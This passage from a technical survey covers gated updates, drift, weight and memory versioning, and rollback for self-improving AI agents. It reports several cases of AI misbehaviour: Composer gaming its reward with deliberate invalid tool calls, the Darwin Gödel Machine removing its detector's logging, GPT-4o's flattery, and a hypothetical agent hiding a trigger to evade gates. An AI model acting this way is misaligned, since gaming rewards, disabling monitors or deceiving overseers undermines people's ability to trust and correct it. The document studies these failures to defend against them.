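Lonkar tested the calculation in a simulation that used random numbers and no actual agent. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, and each candidate was equally likely to be helpful, with a true gain of 0.25, or harmful, with a true loss of 0.10. When the evaluator overstated every gain by 0.25, a harmful candidate appeared to gain 0.15, which was above the required 0.05. A naive rule that ignored this bias accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns, while the calibrated rule accepted none. About three campaigns would contain no harmful candidates by chance, so the naive rule probably accepted a harmful candidate in every campaign that had one.

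When the evaluator overstated gains by only 0.10, harmful candidates appeared to make no difference and neither rule accepted any. The difference between the rules therefore depends on the bias being large enough to push a harmful candidate over the acceptance threshold, and the simulation doesn't measure how biased real evaluators are. Calibration also fails if its tasks are unrepresentative. In another simulation, the bias was 0.25 on the real tests but only 0.05 on the calibration tasks, and the calibrated rule accepted harmful candidates in all 3,000 campaigns.

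The method also requires a very large number of tasks. Lonkar gives an example with three tests, in which the first candidate's true effect is 0.10 better than each margin. For the gate to pass this candidate reliably, each test needs about 17,000 tasks for evaluation and 68,000 for calibration, and the trusted procedure has to score both versions on every calibration task. If the trusted procedure judged the candidate directly, the same formula would require only about 4,200 tasks. Under these worst-case limits, an operator who can run the calibration would do better without the biased evaluator. Calibration could still be worthwhile if one set of tasks served many candidates, but Lonkar requires a new set for each because an update can change how the evaluator responds to the agent's output.

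A candidate that passes then enters a canary stage, where it handles a small share of the work with limited permissions while the operator watches for problems. The agent is not allowed to modify the candidate during this stage. Live use begins only after the candidate has passed its tests, unlike in the Harness.

### Drift through small accepted changes

A gate can approve a series of changes that each look harmless but together do serious damage. Suppose it lets every new version score up to 0.05 lower on any one skill than the version before. After ten accepted updates, the agent could have lost 0.5 on that skill without failing a test. The medical literature calls this decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the approval of updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly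 under policies with no guaranteed error rate. Policies that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most beneficial updates.

*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that comparing every candidate with the starting version prevents losses from adding up. If the gate allows a loss of up to η and its measurements are accurate to within ε, no skill can fall more than η + 2ε below its starting level, however many updates the gate accepts. With η = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.09. A gate can also compare each skill with its best past score, which also protects later gains.

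They simulated agents whose edits often improved one skill at the expense of another. When the gate compared each candidate only with the version before it, at least one skill fell more than 0.2 below its starting level in 20 to 58 percent of runs. With either fixed comparison, this happened in fewer than 1 percent of runs.

Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, rewrite its own prompt for six kinds of maths problem. When edits were accepted on the average score alone, some skill fell by more than 0.2 in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13 runs, so an operator who tested only the final prompt would have missed every case. None of the 30 runs with a fixed comparison had such a loss. Comparing with the previous version worked just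 as well, but the runs were too short to test slow drift, because those with a check on each skill averaged only about four accepted edits. Checking each skill also reduced the improvement, from 0.44 to 0.37 when edits were compared with the starting version and to 0.34 when they were compared with the best past scores.

The starting version can become too low a standard for judging later ones. In an example from Ma and Wu, a skill's score rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and then falls to 0.26. The last version still passes a test that allows a loss of 0.05 from the start, even though it scores 0.64 below the peak. They suggest making a later version the new standard once tests confirm that it is at least as good as the current one.

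Lonkar allows operators to replace the reference version too, but only after a "bridge" test compares the new reference with the old one. If each replacement may lose up to ρ and a candidate may be up to ε worse than the latest reference, then after K replacements the total loss from the original is at most ε + Kρ. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.02 and four replacements, the limit is 0.13. It holds only if every test measures the same thing on the same kinds of task. Bridge tests also need an old reference that still runs, which is one reason keeping earlier versions makes a gate more effective.

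The Self-Healing Harness measures its saved cases against fixed scores. It also retests all the accepted rules together and fails them if any saved case drops by 0.05 or more on any score. Drift still seems to have occurred on the app tasks with the GPT-5.6 Luna model. In the first quarter of the run, the agent scored 0.017 higher with the Harness than without it, but by the last quarter it scored 0.016 lower, as the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. The retest couldn't have detected this decline because it was small, spread over many tasks and measured on work that wasn't in the saved cases. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have had too many to search through. Either way, the operator would want a limit on the total number of rules as well as a test for each one.

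### What the tests leave out

More testing can make a gate worse if the tests measure the wrong thing. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies agents with several overlapping safety rules. If either of two rules would stop a file-handling agent from deleting a file in use, the agent can drop one without any test result getting worse, but it then depends on the other. The gate may even select the shorter instructions because the agent finishes more tasks with them.

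In one experiment, So and colleagues gave an agent four written rules against using other people's login details, then repeatedly proposed deleting one of the rules. A gate that accepted any change that improved task success left the agent unprotected in five of six runs. Another gate also tested each proposed change 120 times for harm, and the agent was still protected at the end of all six runs. But in five of them, deleting one more rule could have removed the protection.

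In their simulated clean-up service, the gate allowed a rule to be deleted only if a significance test showed that the deletion improved task success. One rule protected users by making the agent ask permission before deleting a file, but it reduced task success by 15 percentage points because some users didn't reply. The agent kept this rule in all six runs with 20 tasks per test but lost it in all six with 40, because the larger test could detect that the agent did better without it. The sample sizes calculated above would make this problem worse for a gate that doesn't measure harm.

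Lost safeguards may matter only after something else changes. One set of instructions still seemed safe with the experiment's DeepSeek model, which misused login details in 2.5 percent of runs. When So and colleagues gave the same instructions to the weaker Qwen3-30B, it misused login details in 57.5 percent of runs. Operators should therefore treat a change of model as a new candidate, even if the instructions stay the same.

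So and colleagues suggest either keeping safety rules out of the agent's reach or testing each candidate several times with a different safeguard removed each time. With the second method, none of the six login runs ended unprotected, and task success didn't fall. But in one version of the clean-up service, it reduced task success by 35 percentage points because the gate kept safeguards that interfered with the task. Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their results don't show how often agents would propose them.

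A test can also approve harmful changes if it counts only the errors people notice. Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated an automated system that screens loan applicants and adapts when a regulator reinterprets a rule. Analysts reviewed every applicant the system flagged but only 5 percent of those it cleared, so they noticed most false alarms but few missed cases. A gate that counted only the errors they noticed accepted 550 changes, of which 309 were harmful. Many of the harmful changes reduced false alarms by flagging fewer people. In 49 of 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than a tenth of the cases it should have flagged. A gate that used fully labelled past cases accepted 144 of 7,449 candidates, and none of the 144 was harmful on a separate set of past cases. Neither the agent nor the program proposing changes was a language model, and a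 language model would probably find stranger ways to reduce visible errors.

### Rejecting the right change

In another of Akhtyamov's experiments, the gate kept using answers from before the regulator's reinterpretation. It rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct one 470 times, because it counted any change that followed the new rule as a mistake. Someone had to write the new rule in a form the software could use and relabel the past cases before the agent could adapt. The file-handling agent would have the same problem if its employer changed the policy on which files to keep. Rolling back to version 7 wouldn't help, because version 7 follows the old policy too.

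A very strict limit on damage can also block a good change. Akhtyamov's gate rejected any candidate that got more than 0.5 percent of previously correct cases wrong. For the largest rule change, random errors alone could exceed that limit, and the system recovered in only five of ten runs. Raising the limit to 1 percent let it recover in all ten, with no harmful changes accepted. *GRASP* (2026) describes a gate that weighs fixes against new failures but also caps the number of new failures. Weighing them makes sense for ordinary tasks, where a fix can compensate for a failure, but less sense when a failure might delete somebody's only copy of a file.

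Ma and Wu found that using a gate can produce worse results than using none. In a simple simulation, a robot learned ten pushing tasks one after another, with a limit of 2,000 test trials at each stage. Without a gate, a training method that also practised old tasks reached 100 percent success. Their more efficient gate missed about 60 percent of the chances to adopt a good update, and final success was 60 percent. A gate that used Hoeffding's inequality accepted no updates, and success stayed at 31 percent.

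But when the robot trained only on the newest task and had no gate, it kept forgetting the earlier ones and ended at 28 percent. A gate is therefore more useful when the agent often proposes bad updates, as it did in the Self-Healing Harness experiments. An operator can estimate how useful a gate would be by running it for a while without enforcing its decisions and checking how many of the rejected updates would have helped. This should be done in a test environment where a bad update can't do lasting damage.

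A fixed gate may also have a legal advantage in Europe. Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as a "substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its original assessment and technical documentation. Akhtyamov argues that a provider could satisfy this by specifying what the agent may edit and the gate's criteria for accepting an edit. No regulator has reviewed that argument, and it would be harder to make for an agent that can write anything into its instructions.

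### An evaluator the agent can influence

An agent can disable its own evaluator without intending to deceive anyone. So and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, which removed the logging that its hallucination detector relied on. An evaluator that collects its own records would be harder to disable this way. In *RegenHarness* (2026), a system for robot agents, the process that writes updates has no permission to weaken its acceptance test or the lower-level safety controls. Tayebati and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the gate and the saved cases out of the agent's reach.

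An agent may learn the wrong lesson even from an evaluator it can't edit. During development of the Self-Healing Harness, the language models scoring the agent's work penalised it for using the Harness's own tools. Tayebati and colleagues found these harmless tool calls cited as faults in about 14 percent of the explanations they sampled. The share fell to 0.17 percent after they corrected the instructions. If they hadn't noticed the problem, the agent could have improved its scores by writing rules against using the tools.

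Test results can also give an agent a way to influence its scores. When Hamm and Zhang selected prompts using only ten problems of each type, the selected prompts' gains were overstated by 0.068 if the model editing them had seen the problems. The gains were still overstated by 0.046 if it hadn't, because repeatedly choosing the highest score on a small test favors prompts that scored well by luck. With 40 problems of each type, the overstatement was about 0.01 in both cases.

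They recommend telling the agent only whether each candidate passed, which reveals so little that the gate can safely reuse the same hidden test set many times. For an agent with one measured skill, 1,000 candidates and at most 20 acceptances, their formula requires about 120,000 tasks to measure every gain to within 0.05. Fresh tests for every candidate would require about 12 million tasks. But with a reused test set, the gate would have to run each candidate on all 120,000 tasks, for a total of 120 million runs. Reuse therefore saves work creating tests but requires more computing.

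A yes-or-no answer also does little to help an honest agent fix a rejected rule. The operator can provide a separate set of practice cases with full results and keep the gate's cases hidden, as Hamm and Zhang do.

An agent could still write a candidate that behaves well in every test and badly when it meets some rare file name. A capable agent that wanted to evade the gate could easily get past five replayed sessions, and even thousands of fresh tests might never include that file name. Limits on permissions are more useful here because they don't depend on predicting the agent's behaviour. If version 8 has no access to the payroll folder, it can't delete the payroll files, whatever its instructions are.

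## Keeping versions of model weights

Training could also teach the file-handling agent to check file paths. Its operator would collect sessions in which it deleted the wrong file, reward it for checking first, and adjust its weights to make checking more likely. The new rule, "verify the target path", would not be stored as a line of text that someone could find and delete. But the operator can copy the weights before training and later restore version 7 without knowing what changed in version 8.

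The rule is hard to find because training spreads each lesson over nearly the whole model. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with 30 billion parameters during reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. A single update changed more than 99 percent of the weights in the high-precision copy that the training software keeps. Each update also mixes lessons from many sessions.

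Later lessons build on earlier ones too. In a toy model, the output is the product of two weights, both starting at 1. The first lesson raises the first weight to 2. The second lesson requires an output of 6, so training raises the second weight to 3. If the operator then removes the first lesson by resetting the first weight to 1, the output falls to 3 and the second lesson is lost as well.

Subtraction sometimes works well enough in real models, as in task arithmetic, where researchers add or subtract the whole weight change from a training run. But the resulting model has never been run, so the operator has to test it like any other candidate, whereas version 7 already has a track record.

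### What training damages

Training on one subject can damage unrelated skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four unrelated tasks. On average, 3.56 percent of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, so a gate based only on average scores would have detected almost no change, although about one answer in 14 had changed between right and wrong. To see the losses, an operator needs the old version's answers to the same questions, or the old version itself.

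The damage depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Cho and colleagues trained a smaller model to judge whether a text supports or opposes a claim, and did two runs at each of five rates.

| Learning rate | Change on the new task (points) | Worst change on an old task (points) | Old correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | −0.5 | 97% |
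| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | −2.2 | 95% |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | −9.6 | 90% |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | −19.6 | 82% |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | −63.2 | 33% |

The new-task result at the second rate varied a lot between runs, but the losses on old tasks grew steadily. At a rate of 0.000003, the model learned the new task nearly as well as at the lowest rate but lost almost 20 points on an old one. An operator who tested only the new task would probably have accepted the model.

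Mixing practice on old tasks into the training data reduces forgetting. When Cho and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the claim-judging task alone, its average accuracy on four other tasks fell by 4.3 points. They then added questions and answers about a separate set of old tasks, generated by a frozen copy of the model from before the update. Average accuracy on the same four tasks rose by 1.1 points, and the model learned the new task equally well. A stored version 7 can therefore help train a better version 8. If the total number of examples is fixed, however, practice on old tasks replaces some of the new examples. In a test with the medical questions, this cut the worst loss from 1.6 points to 0.7 but also cut the gain on the new task from 1.2 points to 0.5.

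Training a copy causes as much forgetting as training in place. But the original version still has the old skills, so the operator can go back to it or send certain tasks to it.

### Checkpoints, adapters and deltas

The simplest way to keep a version is to save a full checkpoint, which is a copy of all the weights. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it every hour would take about 17,500 terabytes a year. Anthropic has promised to keep its released models, but there are far fewer of those than the versions an agent would produce if it trained every hour.

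A low-rank adapter is much smaller because it leaves the original weights alone and adds a correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. Training changes only A and B. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns contains 67 million weights, but with r = 4 its adapter contains only 65,536, or about 0.1 percent as many. At that ratio, an adapter for the trillion-parameter model takes 2 GB, and a year of hourly adapters takes about 17.5 TB.

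Rolling back an adapter means unloading it and loading an earlier one. But a small adapter can make only a limited kind of change, and it is meant for the exact base model it was trained on. Some operators merge an adapter into the base weights to simplify running the model. If they then discard the original weights, they have made an in-place update, because rounding may prevent them from recovering those weights exactly by subtracting the adapter.

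With sparse deltas, training can change any weight, but each version saves only the weights that differ in the copy that users run. This works because models usually run at lower precision than they train. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. If each update moves the weight by 0.000003, it takes about 13 updates in the same direction to change the weight in the running model. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that in one 8-billion-parameter model, only 1.27 percent of the weights changed by a training step still differed after rounding.

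The files are correspondingly small. Miahi and Belilovsky's deltas for a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about a coding model from the software company Cursor, describes saving a delta after every training step. Each delta takes up a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion parameters, and data centres in the US and Europe rebuild the current weights from the shared chain of deltas. The engineers used this chain to send weights quickly over ordinary networks, but it could also serve as a version history.

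Miahi and Belilovsky's deltas would need some changes to be used for storing past versions. They contain the new values of the changed weights, so they can turn version 7 into version 8 but not the reverse, just as the account entry "set Martin's account to $110" can't be reversed without the earlier balance. To recover earlier versions, an operator can save the old values alongside the new ones, or keep an occasional full checkpoint and rebuild from there. A damaged delta would also corrupt every later version built from it, so each delta carries a hash of the weights it should produce, and the receiving computer rejects any result that doesn't match.

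Deltas also grow when they cover more training. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research that compared models at longer intervals and found changes in 5 to 30 percent of the weights. The table is based on the assumption that an hour's training changes the weights little enough for a delta to take 1 percent of the full size.

| Saved every hour for a trillion-parameter model | Size of each | Total per year |
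|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 2 TB | 17.5 PB |
| Sparse delta, plus a full checkpoint every week | 20 GB | about 280 TB |
| Adapter, with one copy of the base model | 2 GB | about 20 TB |

With weekly checkpoints, restoring the last version before a new checkpoint requires applying 167 deltas in order. Making the deltas also takes working space, because many systems keep a full copy of the previous weights to find what changed (*AReaL-DTE*, 2026).

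### What else a rollback needs

An operator who only wants to run version 7 again needs its weights, the instructions that went with them and the software that ran them. Composer 2 shows why the software matters. It is built on a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many "experts", which are specialised groups of weights. Small differences in arithmetic between two programs can send the same text through different experts. To deal with this during training, Cursor records which experts are used when one program runs the model, and mostly reuses the same ones in the program that trains it. Cursor also tests checkpoints with fixed versions of its server software and code editor, so that the model behaves as it will for users. An operator rolling back to an earlier model would need a record of those versions too.

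After a rollback, the operator can use a hash to confirm that the weights are the right ones, and scores over many tasks to confirm that the whole system performs as it used to. The operator can't confirm the rollback by checking for exactly the same answers as before, because two answers can start out alike and then diverge even with identical weights and the same random seed. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*.

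Resuming training from version 7 requires storing much more. The low-precision copy leaves out small changes that haven't yet crossed the rounding threshold. In the example above, a weight might have made 12 of the 13 moves it needed, and restarting from the rounded copy would lose them. The operator needs the high-precision weights, at four bytes each, and the optimiser state, usually two running averages per weight, also at four bytes each. That comes to 12 TB for the trillion-parameter model, or 105 PB a year if saved hourly. Sparse deltas hardly help, because nearly all the high-precision weights change at every update. A reasonable compromise is to save this full training state once a week and the running weights every hour.

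The training data is also worth keeping, apart from personal data that someone may have to erase. Suppose the operator discovers in June that a batch of sessions from March taught the agent something harmful. Going back to the version before that batch would also discard everything the agent has learned since. With the data and the old training state, the operator can retrain from that point without the bad sessions. This takes a lot of computing, but it is the most reliable way to remove the harmful lesson without losing the later ones.

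### The GPT-4o rollback

Restoring the old weights was a fairly small part of OpenAI's response to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend from early usage and user feedback. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. They then started the rollback, which took a day because they wanted to keep the service stable. The whole episode lasted about five days.

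A prompt written to restrain a faulty model may not suit the model that replaces it, so operators should record which prompt belongs with which weights and restore them together.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes favour a more agreeable answer. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

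OpenAI's trial with a small number of users relied partly on the same ratings that had probably helped cause the fault. None of the automated tests used to approve releases measured flattery, though researchers at the company were already studying related problems. The expert testers didn't flag it either, because some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI expected the update's effects to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance, which gave users less reason to look for a change.

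Because OpenAI had combined the changes into one set of weights, the rollback removed the good ones along with the bad. Keeping a separate version with each change would have helped staff find the harmful combination, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each added change. Three changes allow eight combinations, including using none of them, and ten allow 1,024. Adding changes one at a time and testing after each would be more practical, although it slows releases.

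### Retraining every few hours

Cursor has trained its coding models on live use at a much faster pace. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. If the tests show no significant decline, it deploys the new checkpoint. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, covers the model that suggests code as a user types. For that model, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

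A five-hour cycle could produce up to 1,752 versions a year. For a trillion-parameter model, storing all of them as full checkpoints would take about 3.5 PB, while storing them as deltas of 20 GB each would take about 35 TB. Keeping a version for every update is therefore practical at this pace.

Judging every version is harder. OpenAI took about two days after GPT-4o's release to recognise the problem with it. In that time, a company on a five-hour cycle could release nine or ten more versions, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Having so many candidates also requires larger tests. The 1,752nd candidate would need about 14,700 paired tests to show that a measured gain of 0.05 wasn't luck, according to the previous section's formula for a series of candidates.

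A single update may not bring a gain that large. In a live trial of an earlier Composer model, training on real use increased the share of its edits that users kept by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 percent. A gate that accepted only updates with a clear improvement would probably reject most of the useful ones. It makes more sense to test each update only for damage, by comparing it with a fixed earlier version.

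Jackson and colleagues describe two ways their models learned to exploit the reward. At first, the company discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a correction, the model would have edited code far less often, but the company noticed the trend and fixed the reward.

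A habit like this can develop over dozens of versions, none of which looks much worse than the last, so going back one version does little. An operator who has kept every version can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the start of the problem, and so on. Finding the first bad version among a month's 144 takes at most eight rounds, if the fault stayed once it appeared and the tests can detect it. The operator also has to fix the reward before training resumes, or the restored model may learn the habit again.

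Rolling back to an earlier version also makes some recent data less useful. This kind of training works best on sessions that the current model produced, and the newest sessions came from versions that are no longer in use. If the operator records which version produced each session, as Cursor did when it trained Composer 2, it can decide which sessions to reuse.

### Models that edit their own weights

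In all of these cases, people ran the training. Fan and colleagues tested whether a model can improve its own weights without any training. They gave models from the Qwen3.5 family access to their own weights, their graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming session in which the usual training calculations were blocked. A model could write new values into an edited version and run it against the original up to 20 times. The editing model's weights stayed fixed, so a bad edit couldn't impair its judgement of that edit. At the end, the model submitted or withdrew the edit.

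The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, went through eight sessions in which the researchers' software also used 256 practice problems the model hadn't seen to check any edit it wanted to keep. The model then made the final decision. It withdrew in five sessions. In three of those, it had rejected every edit after its own tests, and in the other two, the software's check had shown almost no gain. Fan and colleagues evaluated the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, of which the original model solved 57.2 percent.

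| Session | Gain in the check (points) | Gain on new problems (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The 6.6-point gain in session 8 came from adding 0.5 to one set of parameters in 48 of the model's layers. This is strong evidence that a model can make useful changes to its own weights. But the check poorly predicted the size of the gain, since it gave the same result for the edits in sessions 1 and 8. It also allowed only a quarter as much text per answer as the final evaluation.

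Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and accuracy rose every time, partly because of the order of the sessions. Every session started from the original weights, and the check compared each edit with those weights, not with the version in use. If session 1 had come after session 2, the same rule would have replaced a model that solved 61.3 percent of the problems with one that solved 57.8 percent. A gate should therefore compare each candidate with the active version as well as with a fixed reference.

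The smaller models did much worse. In an earlier set of sessions without the outside check, the 9-billion-parameter model mostly added random noise to its weights. It tested the results only on problems it already got wrong, so it couldn't detect any loss of accuracy, and it submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. Any protected case would have exposed the damage. Because the original weights still existed, the operator would lose only the time spent on the session.

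Even a correct decision can fail to take effect. In its first session, the 27-billion-parameter model decided to withdraw its edit and wrote code to remove it, but the software didn't run code in the final message. The edit stayed in storage, though Fan and colleagues counted it as withdrawn based on the model's stated decision. In a live system, this failure could put a rejected edit into use. The gate should adopt only versions it has recorded as accepted, and never rely on the agent to delete rejected ones.

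Fan and colleagues argue that people can read these edits and revert them like Git commits, because each is a short program that names the weights it changes. The edits are easier to read than the result of a training run, but running the program backwards doesn't always restore the old weights. Suppose a parameter is 0.001 and an edit adds 0.5. BF16 numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.004 apart, so the computer rounds 0.501 to 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 then gives zero instead of the original 0.001. To be able to undo any edit exactly, the operator should save the old values.

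Storing only the changed weights can take very little space. In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the model. The damaged copy couldn't solve any problems, and they asked the undamaged model to repair it. The repair changed 158,399 weights. Each change takes four bytes for the position within the matrix and two for the new value, so the delta is about 0.95 MB, compared with 54 GB for the full model. Saving the old values as well would bring it to about 1.3 MB.

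The repaired copy solved 33 percent of the problems, while the original solved 58.5 percent, so restoring the original from storage would have worked much better than the repair. The repair also changed 19 matrices that weren't damaged. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55 percent. Saving an edit in separate parts lets developers find and keep the part that works.

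### Learning during use

Fan and colleagues suggest that deployed models could keep improving in this way between tasks if checks and rollbacks require few resources. They also want a person to confirm each new version before anyone uses it. Their main sessions lasted up to three hours, so a person could review every edit from one agent, and the edits would be easy to store.

Keeping and testing every version would be much harder if a model changed its weights after every request. Cursor's code-suggestion model handles more than 400 million requests a day. If each one produced a 1 MB delta, the deltas would take up 400 TB a day, or 146 PB a year. That is over eight times the storage needed for a year of hourly full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model. A gate also couldn't run thousands of tests on each version.

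A more practical design would start every task from the active version and treat any weight changes during the task as temporary. At the end of each day, the operator could combine the useful lessons into one candidate and test it. Fan and colleagues propose something similar for robots, which would act with fixed weights and rewrite them between episodes. The agent would learn more slowly, because a lesson from one task couldn't help with the next until the candidate had passed its tests.

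This design gives up the strong form of the principle, since most of the temporary versions would disappear. For tasks where the agent can do serious damage, the operator may still want to know exactly which weights produced a particular action. The operator would then have to save the temporary changes, because rerunning the same inputs might not reproduce them.

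## Keeping versions of an agent's memory

An agent that learns by writing notes avoids most of the storage problems of weights, since a note may take up only a kilobyte. But a note can change the agent's behavior as much as training can. When a task begins, the agent or its software searches the memory for entries that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt, where the model usually treats them as facts or instructions.

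Suppose a customer tells the file-handling agent in March that the "Drafts" folder contains nothing important, and the agent saves this as a note. In May, the customer starts keeping contracts there. In June, the customer asks the agent to free some space, and it finds the note and empties the folder. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe similar problems in *Always-On Agents*. For example, a stored preference can silently set a tool's options, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher.

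### Overwriting, merging and summarising

Many memory systems tidy an agent's notes as it works. Overwriting a note destroys the old text, just as overwriting a rule does. Merging or summarising notes is also an in-place update if the system doesn't keep the originals. Suppose an agent has one note to keep customer A's files for seven years and another to delete customer B's drafts after a month. If the agent merges them into "keep files for seven years, but delete drafts after a month", the new note doesn't show which customer asked for what, and the agent may delete customer A's drafts.

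In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) chose 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes, gave it the correct solutions, and had it turn them into written lessons. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on those puzzles fell from 100 percent to 53 percent by the tenth round. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Part of the fall could be chance, because they had picked puzzles the model had just solved. But in ten repeated runs on a set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5 to 38.5 percent.

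They then restricted what the model could do with its lessons over 400 rounds.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Stopping the model from rewriting lessons raised accuracy by about 21 points. Also stopping it from deleting them cut that gain by 14 points, so bad lessons do harm if they stay in use. Hiding earlier lessons from the model helped too, probably because it no longer built new lessons on old mistakes.

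Saving every version of the lessons wouldn't have prevented the decline, but it would have let an operator restore a better one. Zhang and colleagues also let four models manage their own memories in a coding agent. All four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 peaked at 80 percent and ended at 68, while DeepSeek V4 Pro peaked at 40 and ended at 18, below the 28 percent it scored with no memory. Rolling back to the best version would have recovered 10 to 22 points, or somewhat less if some of the peaks were due to luck.

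Raw records keep growing, so they can't replace summaries indefinitely, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can instead keep the records and write each summary as a new version beside them. The dreaming feature described earlier does roughly this. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the feature's documentation, a dream can read up to 100 transcripts of past sessions as well as the old notes. The transcripts let it recover details the notes left out, but it could still carry the notes' mistakes into the new store.

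### Returning to an earlier memory

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory by the operations they deal with. They found 269 on retrieving stored information and 200 on writing it, but only 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback. None of the 435 reports how often agents recover from corrupted memory or what resources recovery takes. Ding and colleagues ran extra searches for work on rollback and deletion, so the imbalance across the whole field may be even greater. The imbalance is shrinking, though, as the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 46 percent in 2026.

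*ChronoMem* is one of the more complete attempts at rollback. Each time the agent writes to its memory, the software does four things as a single operation, so that a crash can't leave the job half done:

1. It adds the change to an event log.
2. It takes a snapshot of the whole memory.
3. It saves a short description of what changed.
4. It moves the pointer to the new version.

A user can then ask for an earlier version in ordinary language, such as "go back to before we talked about the Paris trip." The software searches the descriptions twice, once for matching words and once for similar meaning. It combines the two rankings with the formula

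score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning).

A version that ranks third in both searches scores 0.0317, higher than the 0.0307 for one that ranks first in one search and tenth in the other. Another model then reranks the leading candidates, and the software restores the version that model ranks first.

After the rollback, the agent has to answer as if nothing later had happened. If the customer moved from Leeds to York in May and the agent goes back to April, it should say the customer lives in Leeds. To test this, Su, Zuo and colleagues fed agents entire conversations from two benchmarks, LoCoMo and MemoryAgentBench, then asked them to go back. The requests gave no dates or version numbers.

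The software's first choice was the right version 20.5 percent of the time on LoCoMo and 33.4 percent on MemoryAgentBench, compared with 12.0 and 24.3 percent for a simple combination of the two searches. It is still too inaccurate to restore a version without asking the user. The right version was among its top five candidates 38.9 and 60.2 percent of the time, so a user shown all five would often not find the right one. An operator who knows the version number can skip the search and restore that version directly.

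The table shows how well agents answered questions after the rollback request, averaged over three small models. The LoCoMo score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to go back, leaving its memory unchanged | 2% | 1% |
| Put the whole conversation in the prompt and tell the model to ignore later events | 18% | 20% |
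| Search the old entries without restoring a version | 25% | 34% |
| Restore a version with ChronoMem | 35% | 51% |

Restoring a version clearly helped, although the agents still got about half or more of the answers wrong. On MemoryAgentBench, they answered correctly more often than the software picked the right version, presumably because neighbouring versions often contain the same fact. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the agent has returned to the right point. Measuring how often answers drew on later events would be a more direct test, but the results don't include this. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably be better at ignoring later events when told to.

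ChronoMem also deletes every version after the one it restores. Suppose the agent is on version 500 and the customer wants version 480, but the software restores version 300 instead. It deletes versions 301 to 500, including 480. Someone might be able to rebuild version 480 from the event log, but a rollback shouldn't make that necessary. *MMLA* (2026) proposes a safer rule, in which a rollback adds a new version with the old contents. Version 501 would be a copy of version 300, and the customer could still ask for version 480.

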